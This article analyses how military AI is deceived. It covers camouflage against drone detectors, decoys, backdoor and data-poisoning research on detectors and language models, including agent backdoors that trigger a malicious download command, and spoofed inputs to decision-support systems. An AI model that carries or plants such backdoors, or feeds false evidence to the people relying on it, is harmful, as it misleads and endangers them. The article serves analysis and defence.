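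This kind of paint has some practical advantages over a computed patch. Broad stripes stay visible at distances where a fine pattern blurs, and they cover every side of the truck, so the drone's angle matters less. The painter also doesn't need a copy of the model. But nobody has calculated whether the stripes will raise or lower the model's score. The truck still has a cab, six wheels and a shadow, and is still driving along a road, so the model may well classify it as a truck.

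The Dutch research organisation TNO has produced the best measurements of how much unfamiliar coverings affect a detector. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. Its performance fell substantially when they tested it on real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The photographs were mostly close-ups from ground level, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. The detector mainly had difficulty telling one type from another.

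That distinction matters for the trucks. A drone doesn't need to tell a Ural from a KAMAZ, because both are worth attacking. The Russians would benefit more if it confused military trucks with civilian ones, since both use the same roads.

### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys doesn't expect any one paint scheme to work for long. He told RFE/RL that engineers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain the model, and that the Russians could then change the pattern, so engineers would have to retrain it again. The swirling design may be an early sign of such a change, although two units could just have had different painters.

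The TNO team found a way to train a detector to recognize camouflaged vehicles before many photographs of them exist. They used image-generating models to add camouflage to their existing training pictures, then trained the detector on both the originals and the edited versions. This raised its mean average precision on real vehicles by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 points for netting. Multi-spectral covers were harder because the image generators' training data included few of them. After the researchers tuned one generator on 14 pairs of pictures, the gain for these covers was 4.4 points.

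Black and white stripes are easy to describe in words, so a generator could probably add them to pictures of trucks easily. But Stein and colleagues did not test stripes or pictures taken from drones. A defender who uses this method also still has to guess or notice what the enemy will try next.

Retraining can also cause false alarms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, warned in the Modern Ghana article that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag things that merely resemble it, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle.

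### What people and heat cameras see

Dazzle paint makes a truck much more conspicuous to people, so The War Zone argues that it makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, either directly or through a camera. It adds that engineers could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle painted with them is almost certainly Russian.

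Paint also does little to hide an engine's heat from thermal cameras. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* quotes the Ukrainian military site Defense Express as saying that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the zebra stripes on Russian vehicles at all.

Many of the drones also have a person in control. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human", with AI helping in parts of the process. A person can see through the paint at once, but it may still work if that person relies on software to find targets. On the Hornet, software may flag objects for an operator, who picks one and leaves the drone to attack it. One operator could supervise several drones this way. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, the operator may never look at that part of the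 picture or consider a strike.

The stripes are less likely to help once the operator has chosen the truck, because the drone then only has to keep following it, and a high-contrast pattern might even make that easier. The War Zone's guess that the paint is meant to defeat the search for targets therefore makes more sense than some Russian bloggers' view that it is meant to defeat this final phase.

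### Did the paint work?

Several Russian commentators doubted from the start that the stripes would work. Charter 97 quotes the Telegram channel Two Majors, which joked that they would help only if the truck were driving in a herd of zebras. The channel reported that the commercial AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all identified both the truck and its camouflage. This is weak evidence that a drone would do the same, because those systems are very large models with time to process a clear photograph, while a $6,000 drone has to run a much smaller model on its own processor and search moving video.

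On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint would not stop his forces from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reported the remark without figures, and a commander has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Brave1's spokesman said only that both sides were adapting and declined to give specifics.

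By July the question was still open. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), translated from *The Economist*, predicted that any advantage would be temporary and noted that people still flew most combat drones by remote control. It also reported dazzle patterns on some Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. The spread of the idea shows that someone on the Russian side thinks it is worth trying, but not that it works.

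Videos of burning striped trucks would not show whether the paint works, since Ukraine films the trucks its drones find and has no footage of those they overlook. A useful comparison would count losses per journey for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, by day and by night, because paint that fools cameras but not heat sensors should help mainly in daylight. No such count is public, and even one that was could make the paint look less effective than it is if the Russians painted the trucks on the most dangerous routes first.

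### From hiding to false targets

In November 2026 Russian troops were also setting up false targets along roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Other mannequins sat in small dugouts beside the highways. UNN thinks the Russians probably meant the mannequins to fool drones with machine vision, but acknowledges that there is no reliable data on their effect. A mannequin could just as easily deceive a tired person at a screen, so it is impossible to tell from photographs whether the intended target was a machine.

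A decoy makes financial sense if the enemy spends more attacking it than it cost to make. The prices below come from a War on the Rocks essay by a veteran of the fighting in Ukraine who has since founded a company that develops decoys.

| Decoy | Price | Weapon used against it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Under $10,000 | Western air-defence missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
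| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Under $10,000 | Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile | About $217,000 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Small first-person-view attack drone | About $400, without its payload or special sensor |

The Gerbera and Parodiya are unarmed Russian drones made of foam and wood. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar waves back towards their source, so that it looks like a Shahed attack drone on radar. According to press reports cited in War on the Rocks, such decoys have made up half of some swarms. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what the decoy cost, while a Sting interceptor drone costs a quarter as much as the decoy.

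Ground decoys often cost more than the weapons they use up. A $10,000 inflatable tank would have to absorb 25 drones at $400 each to pay for itself. The essay argues that armies need a disposable emitter costing a fraction of $400, but acknowledges that nobody has documented one in use. Its author sells decoys and so has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the lack of documented use also weakens any claim that cheap electronic decoys have already been shown to work.

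An expensive decoy can be worth its price if it distracts the enemy while something more valuable gets past, and a detection model can make the distraction easier.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an army is searching for 10 missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles. Its model detects 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. These figures are invented, and this accuracy would be good for a real system.

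On average, the model flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 launchers and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 ordinary vehicles. The share of alerts that are real is 9.5 / (9.5 + 9.9), or about 49 percent. Because launchers are so rare, about half the alerts are false before the enemy has done anything.

The enemy now adds 100 decoys, and the model flags each one 80 percent of the time. That produces 80 more alerts:

9.5 / (9.5 + 9.9 + 80) = 0.096

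Only about 10 percent of the alerts are now real. The model detects launchers as well as before, but an analyst who used to check two alerts to find one launcher must now check about ten. If the analysts have time for 20 checks before the launchers move, and can't tell which alerts are more likely to be real, they will find about two launchers instead of nearly all of them.

Raising the threshold is a poor remedy when the decoys look a lot like launchers. Suppose a stricter setting halves the share of decoys flagged, to 40 percent, and cuts other false alarms to 0.2 percent, but also lowers the detection of real launchers to 60 percent. The model would then flag 6 launchers, 2 ordinary vehicles and 40 decoys. Only one alert in eight would be a real launcher, barely better than before, and the model would miss four of the ten launchers.

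Learning to recognise the decoys helps much more. If retraining reduced the share of decoys flagged from 80 to 10 percent and changed nothing else, about 32 percent of alerts would be real. The effect of decoys therefore depends heavily on their quality, not only on their number. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an opponent's algorithms would immediately discount a simple inflatable F-35. He said a convincing decoy needs the right signature and the daily activity of a real aircraft.

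His standard suits an opponent who watches an air base for weeks with several kinds of sensor. A small drone that passes a roadside mannequin once, with a single camera, is much easier to fool.

### A false call for help

The essay in War on the Rocks opens with a deception whose result the author saw. On the night of 5 January 2025, the author was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day. The command post did not know whether the Russians had already taken the trench, but it knew they were listening to its radio. The author called the command centre, pretended to be in the trench and asked for help.

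Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. The Russians had evidently intercepted the call and sent their men to check, so the Ukrainians learned who held the position.

This is the best evidence in the section that a deception changed what an enemy did, although it rests on one participant's account. The author says that the call deceived people, and that an effect on automated classifiers is proposed rather than observed. Software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic and adds it to a map might spread the false report faster and to more people, but it might also flag that no other sensor had detected anyone entering the trench.

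The essay proposes deceiving the whole chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions as well as the enemy commander, with platoons carrying out small deceptions that fit into a larger false picture. Its larger-scale example is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian attack in September 2026. Ukraine's Third Army Corps struck Russian jammers and drone crews, imposed strict information silence and created false signatures, then retook the settlement of Nove. The corps's commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor. Because the corps combined so many measures, it is impossible to say how much the false signatures contributed, or whether they deceived any AI system.

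### What military writers propose

War on the Rocks calls this approach reflexive control, a term from Soviet and Russian military thought. The deceiver supplies information that leads opponents to make the desired decision by their own reasoning. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, a 2004 article by the American analyst Timothy Thomas, summarises how a Russian officer, Colonel Leonenko, applied the idea to computers in the 1990s. Leonenko thought that computers make reflexive control harder because they can process enough data to expose a trick, but that they may also make it easier because they lack human intuition. The Marines' cardboard box illustrates this lack of intuition.

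The Chinese proposal to strike data centres as well as deceive algorithms would appeal to a large power with long-range missiles. A platoon can stage a false radio call, but it has little means of attacking a data centre.

Major Brian Strom of the US Marine Corps came to the subject through infantry tactics. Marines learn to fire at an enemy to keep heads down while others move. In the thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021) points out that an autonomous weapon feels no fear, so fire that does not damage it achieves nothing. Troops would have to deceive it instead, and Strom urges the Pentagon to invest in military uses of adversarial examples and data poisoning.

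Strom compares AI weapons to the war elephants that shocked Roman armies. The Romans eventually beat the elephants by leaving lanes in their formations for them to run through and frightening them with noise. The comparison fits the evidence from Ukraine better than the thesis's recommendation, since the Roman method took few resources and no detailed knowledge of elephants. Tyres and paint resemble that method more than adversarial examples do. That may change as more drones search without a person watching, because more reliable hiding would then be worth more effort.

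An Australian essay in The Forge argues that Australia should specialise in breaking other countries' AI because its main fund for new defence technologies is far too small to match China or the United States. The essay calculates that the fund provides only half a billion dollars over a decade. It proposes two immediate measures, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", to exploit AI's dependence on data and predictability while Australia develops a full strategy.

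The striped trucks suggest one way to exploit military AI's dependence on data. The pattern was probably most useful on the first day, before any Ukrainian engineer had seen it. Within days, photographs were all over social media. An army that expected a war could design several such disguises and keep them hidden until the fighting began, much as air forces reserve some radar settings for wartime. It would have to test them in secret against its own models, without knowing how closely those resembled the enemy's.

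## Can an opponent corrupt a model before it is deployed?

An army that could tamper with the training of an enemy's model could plant a backdoor, teaching the model to ignore a particular mark, then paint that mark on its own vehicles when war began. If it instead saved a new disguise for the first day of the war, it would have to guess whether the model would miss it. Researchers have planted such backdoors in image detectors and language models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an opponent has poisoned a military model in service.

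### Where an outsider can get in

Military developers, like civilian ones, increasingly use public datasets and pre-trained models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible, according to *AutoDetect*, another TNO study (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). A pre-trained model is one that somebody else has already trained on general material. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples.

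Public training data is the easiest part to reach, since anyone can post pictures or text online. An attacker who wants to change labels needs a job at the labelling contractor or access to its files. The publisher of a pre-trained model can plant a backdoor in the model before anyone downloads it. Someone who compromises the training software, or the rented computers it runs on, can alter the training procedure. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), researchers have successfully backdoored detectors through outsourced data, outsourced models and pre-trained models that the victim fine-tuned.

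An opponent can also corrupt a model through its hardware, even after training ends. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform. The change greatly raised the model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attacker needed access to the network and a machine with certain protections switched off, and Nvidia said that strong memory protections block the attack.

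A classified archive of an army's own drone footage is much harder for an opponent to reach than the web. But the Pentagon also gives its staff commercial language models through the GenAI.mil platform, as ExecutiveGov notes, and companies train those models partly on public text.

### How a model learns a trigger

The crudest kind of data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. ExecutiveGov cites research in which corrupting 3 percent of the training data reduced accuracy by 11 percent. Engineers who test the model will notice a drop that large. The attacker may delay deployment but can't control what the model gets wrong.

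Poisoning can also target one object. Suppose an attacker relabels every picture of one type of missile launcher as a civilian lorry. If that launcher appears in 1 percent of the test pictures, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Checking each type of vehicle separately would expose the problem, but only if the test labels are right. If the developers took their test pictures from the same poisoned collection, the model's wrong answers will match the wrong labels and the model will get a good score.

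A backdoor is harder to find because the error appears only with the trigger. The attacker adds a blue square to some of the launcher pictures and changes the labels on those alone. Training then fits the model to both the altered and the unaltered pictures. A toy model can satisfy both with one extra term:

score = *v* − 2*t*

Here *v* measures how much the object looks like a launcher, and *t* is 1 if the blue square is present and 0 if it isn't. The model reports a launcher when the score is above zero. A launcher with *v* = 0.8 scores 0.8 without the square and −1.2 with it. In pictures without the square, the extra term is zero, so the model would give the same answers as a clean one even on a million test pictures. Testers can't try every possible trigger, and they can't find the association by inspecting the weights because a real network spreads it over many of them.

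### Backdoors in detectors

Real detectors are harder to poison than the toy model because they propose many overlapping boxes for each object, and the attacker has to suppress every correct one. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-examined BadDet, a 2022 attack that uses only poisoned data. On everyday photographs, the attack made three detectors give marked objects the attacker's chosen label more than 99 percent of the time. But the detectors still reported the correct label for 45 to 76 percent of those objects, so an analyst would often have seen both labels. Poisoning a larger share of the data did not reliably remove the correct labels.

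Dunnett and colleagues got better results by changing the loss function. They added a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a marked object's true label. The detectors then missed marked objects 97 to 98 percent of the time. In photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger attached, they missed the signs 60 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the detector. On clean everyday photographs, mean average precision fell by about one point for two detectors and six points for the third.

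This attacker has to control the training or supply the pre-trained model. If a victim downloads such a model, fine-tuning it on clean data may not remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning on 2 or 4 percent of the clean training set, the model still failed to detect more than 40 percent of marked objects in most tests. However, an army adapting a general model to recognise military vehicles would normally retrain it much more than that.

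The trigger must also work wherever it appears in the camera's view. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with a trigger that was always in the top left corner. When they tested it in 144 positions across the picture, it worked only about 4 percent of the time on average. They then photographed a mug from several sides and pasted it into training pictures at different sizes and positions, which made the backdoor respond across the whole image. A mug also attracts less suspicion than a coloured square. It would be too small to work from the air, at only about two pixels wide in images like those in the roof-decal tests, but a fuel can or a folded tarpaulin might work.

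### A test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tried to poison a detector of military vehicles. They built their own dataset, MilCivVeh, because few datasets of military vehicles are public. It contains 1,456 pictures from online sources, with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks. They put a colourful square patch in the corner of some training pictures and relabelled every object in those pictures as a military truck. If the attack worked, the patch would later make the detector label every object in view a military truck.

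Poisoning the training pictures worked badly. With 20 percent of them poisoned, the patch succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the best result was 39 percent. At 40 percent, it was 52 percent. But by then the detector's score on clean pictures, which combines misses and false alarms, had fallen from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop any competent tester would have noticed.

The detectors also classified objects as trucks in pictures without a patch, often at a similar or higher rate. They seem to have learned mainly that trucks are common, because the attackers had mislabelled so many objects as trucks. Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that military detectors are vulnerable, but their experiment is better evidence that bad labels damage a model than that an enemy could make it fail with a patch.

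Their defence, AutoDetect, searches the training pictures for patches before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patterns poorly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error at every pixel, then averages it within a 25-by-25-pixel window that slides across the picture. It flags the picture if the window with the highest average error is unusually bad compared with those in clean pictures, for example worse than 95 percent of them.

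The team measured how often AutoDetect rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, compared with 0.902 for the best existing method the team ran on it. On two collections of everyday photographs, AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970. It needs some clean pictures from the defender's own field for comparison, but 99 were enough here, and a person can check that many by hand.

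It does much worse on small patches. Against patches of 10 by 10 pixels, it scored 0.503 on everyday photographs, no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such patches may be too small to poison a model effectively, but the 39 percent success rate in their own results came from a 10-pixel patch, which is some reason to doubt this. A picture of a banana was also harder to detect than the other patches, so an everyday object like the mug could well go undetected.

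When poisoned pictures are rare, most alerts are false, as with rare missile launchers. The team tested AutoDetect on equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures. If only 100 pictures in 100,000 were poisoned, a method that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 4,995 clean ones. Those 5,090 pictures would still be far fewer to check than the full 100,000.

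### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker may need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to corrupt a language model, however much text the model is trained on. This finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be well over 100,000 documents.

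The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. At the standard setting, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

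The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

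ExecutiveGov's article says that 250 documents are enough to corrupt a language model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights. Anthropic's own account leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study trained models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and which an officer would immediately recognise as a fault. A model that described one country's troop movements as routine, with no obvious sign of a fault, would be far more useful to an enemy, but the study did not try to build one.

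The main experiment also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned a finished assistant to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the test assumed an attacker who could write part of the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the web. In another test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

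The result doesn't carry over easily to detectors. MilCivVeh is so small that poisoning 30 percent of it took no more than about 400 pictures, which is not far from 250 documents. The attack on the vehicle detector still mostly failed, even with such a large share of the data poisoned.

### Getting the poison in, and making it subtle

Writing 250 documents is trivial. Getting them into a company's training data is the harder part, as Anthropic acknowledges. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages in a large public crawl of the web. When they simulated planting text there, 71.9 percent of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of that survived the filters for language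 and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 succeeds, so an attacker would need to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 comments. Automated accounts could do that. But some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack than making a model produce gibberish. They targeted agents, in which a language model issues commands to a computer. Their poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software fix, that a certain kind of folder name calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The team then trained the models on clean data to turn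 them into working agents.

The largest model, with 4 billion weights, still issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests that contained such a folder name. It almost never issued the command without the trigger. On general tests, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. A folder name is a worrying trigger because the victim supplies it, so the attacker could choose one that appears only on the target's computers.

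This took about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the text, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of requests, again with 32 tries each. The command was also always the same. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, which subtle sabotage of an intelligence assessment would probably require.

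The two teams found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, success rose from 13 percent in the smallest model to 93 percent in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and larger models kept less of it after clean training, with about 40 percent of the effect remaining at 65 million weights and under 15 percent at 709 million. The results may differ because a fixed response to a trigger lasts better than a general leaning. The models that armed forces buy are much larger than any of these, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

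### What the lack of a confirmed case means

ExecutiveGov's October 2026 overview of the threat to American defence AI relies on studies and scenarios and names no military system that an enemy has poisoned. Its closest real example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tries to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Researchers found that popular chatbots cite the network's pages, but a chatbot can find those pages through a live search, so the citations don't show that the network corrupted any model's training.

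The lack of reported cases is weak evidence either way. A victim would have reason to keep the discovery secret, and a working backdoor shows no sign until someone uses it. The experiments can't settle the question, because researchers typically test such attacks under unusually controlled conditions, as DARPA notes in a programme description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025).

### The case for covert poisoning

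In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia, beginning in peacetime. Under American law, this would be covert action, which requires a finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti argues that poisoning a model takes far fewer resources than finding and repairing the damage, and that even suspecting it could make an enemy distrust its targeting software and return to slower human methods.

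The first difficulty is getting access to the enemy's programme. Conti thinks the most effective route would be an engineer inside it who secretly works for the United States, but that this would also be the hardest and riskiest. As evidence that there are openings, Conti notes that more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there, but those who stay are not working in Chinese weapons laboratories. An agent with access could instead copy the model or report its weaknesses, which would give the United States something it could check.

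An attacker would find it hard to check the effects of poisoning. Conti concedes that poisoning would only make misidentification statistically more likely. TNO's success rates varied widely with patch size, in no clear pattern, even though the team could train and test as often as it liked. A foreign intelligence service might get one attempt, years before a war, and never learn whether the enemy had since replaced the model.

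A backdoor is also difficult to use without revealing it. American vehicles would have to carry the trigger, so many soldiers would see it, even if few knew its purpose. After several unexplained misses, the enemy could compare the pictures, find the common mark and train its model to search for it, which would make the vehicles easier to find. Conti also warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

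Poisoning can also affect systems beyond its target. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an attempt to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. To limit such harm, Conti proposes aiming only at military systems and using triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations. An agent inside one laboratory could plausibly do this, but it is much less plausible with public data, the easiest way in, because allies, hospitals and the Pentagon's own suppliers may also download it.

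Other countries could also poison data used by the United States, which Conti considers particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. This weakens the case for the proposal more than the post suggests, since a country that depends heavily on shared data has more to lose if poisoning becomes normal. Others might poison that data even if the United States held back. The methods are public, and TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a protest movement that already encourages people to poison training data. The United States would have to protect its own data either way.

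## How can analysis and decision-support software be misled while it is running?

An opponent without access to a model's training data can still influence the data it receives once it is in use. Decision-support systems continuously take in intercepted messages, satellite images, ship positions, news reports and social media posts, some of which the opponent can write or stage. This false evidence can mislead the system without any change to the model's weights.

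### Why more sources help both sides

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which the software combines three kinds of evidence about one site: intercepted talk between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving nearby. Suppose there is at first a 1 percent chance that the site holds an armoured unit, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each kind of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if the unit is there as if it isn't. Each report then multiplies the odds by ten:

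1 : 99 → 10 : 99 → 100 : 99 → 1,000 : 99

With the three reports, the chance that the unit is there rises from 1 percent to 9, then 50, then 91. No single report would justify a strike, but the three together might, so an army has good reason to add commercial and open sources to its own sensors.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. If one enemy officer staged the radio conversation, parked some decoys and had a friend post about them, the three reports together provide roughly as much evidence as one. Software that treats them as independent will still calculate 91 percent, when the right answer is closer to 9 percent.

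Classifying the intercept doesn't make it reliable either. Classification restricts who may read it, but the speakers may still have known that someone was listening. The false radio call at Kotlyne worked because the Russians trusted what they overheard.

More feeds also give an opponent more ways to insert false data. Maven has at least 179 feeds. If an opponent had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of corrupting each feed, and the chances were independent, the probability of corrupting at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁹, or about 83 percent. One corrupt feed will seldom determine an assessment, because the others may contradict it. An added feed helps the deceiver most when it covers something that no other source covers.

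Adversaries can also exploit automatic alerts. Palantir's MetaConstellation can notify users when conditions they have set are met, according to Wood and colleagues. If the rule is "more than five ships near this port", an opponent who guesses it can trigger the alert deliberately by sending six ships, or avoid it by sending five or fewer.

### The Chinese merchant ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN first reported the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells it in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence, open-source information and details from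 the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for making nuclear weapons. The analyst had AI write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and found the mistake.

None of the published accounts mentions deception by an opponent. CNN's sources blame the chatbot, and one of them called the report "entirely false". Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but in their letter they refer only to a "potential" AI hallucination, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material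 they released does not independently establish what happened. Nobody has shown that an opponent deceived the chatbot, but on present evidence the case shows a weakness that one could exploit.

Because the shipper supplies the description of the cargo, a deceiver might have produced the same error on purpose with a few ambiguous entries. The Week (2025) reported that in November 2025 American special forces had boarded a ship off Sri Lanka and seized Chinese-made components allegedly on their way to Iran, including spectrometers and gyroscopes, which have both civilian and military uses. A false report of a similar cargo would have fitted what analysts already expected, and could have drawn aircraft and a boarding team away from somewhere the deceiver cared about more.

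The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because putting the chatbot's answer in the standard format made it look like every other intelligence report. Officials seem to have learned how the analyst produced it only when they went back to check.

### False ships and false pictures

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and satellites collect the messages, and tracking companies turn them into maps. The messages carry no proof of who sent them, so someone with a transmitter can pose as any ship in any place. Someone who supplies data to a tracking site may also be able to submit messages that no ship sent.

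In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. The naval analyst H I Sutton reported in USNI News that both ships were in port at Odesa the whole time, visible on live webcams.

A webcam quickly settled the matter in Odesa, but the open ocean has no webcams. Suppose a ship broadcasts a false position, and the next satellite picture, three hours later, shows empty water there. At 20 knots, the ship could by then be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its true position when the deception began. The defender now knows the broadcast was false, but has to search a circle of about 11,300 square nautical miles without knowing where its centre is, and so is worse off than before the deception.

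A false identity can be more useful to a deceiver than a false position. *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026) tracks disguised Chinese vessels in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. If a coastguard ship transmits the identity of a fishing boat, the false identity goes straight into the database. Because the position is correct, a satellite image of a vessel there will seem to confirm the identity unless someone checks the vessel's size and shape.

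American forces could use the same method against Chinese software. MizarVision, a Chinese company, tracks the US military using satellite images, AIS and ADS-B (the equivalent broadcast for aircraft). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company boasts on its website that it has exposed the refuelling patterns of US carrier groups and tracked American missiles through the Asia-Pacific in real time. Anyone who relies on broadcast positions to find an aircraft carrier depends partly on what the crews of its escorts and supply aircraft choose to broadcast. But MizarVision does not publish a client list, so the Americans could not be sure whom they were deceiving.

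AI has also made documents and pictures cheap to forge, as Homeland Security Newswire observes, but older methods can still cause confusion. CBS News' *Disinformation campaign uses fake footage to claim attack on USS Eisenhower* describes false claims that a Houthi missile had struck an American carrier in the Red Sea. Doctored images and fake videos followed, and pro-Chinese and pro-Russian accounts spread them further. The US Navy knew where its carrier was and could dismiss the claims at once. An allied government or a shipping company that followed the war through open-source software had less information to check them against.

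Human review is less likely to catch a convincing forged picture than the altered satellite images in GeoThreat. Those images made a model describe a housing estate as a car park, but a person who opened one would still see houses. A convincing forgery shows the same false scene to both the model and the analyst who checks its work.

### Planted web pages

The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known attempt to fill the sources chatbots use with false material. ExecutiveGov notes that popular chatbots have cited its pages, but that doesn't show how often users would encounter the propaganda.

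Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false stories differ widely. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that they repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found less cause for alarm in the *HKS Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. They found little sign that the network had manipulated the models. The references appeared mostly where reliable pages on the subject were scarce, which researchers call a data void.

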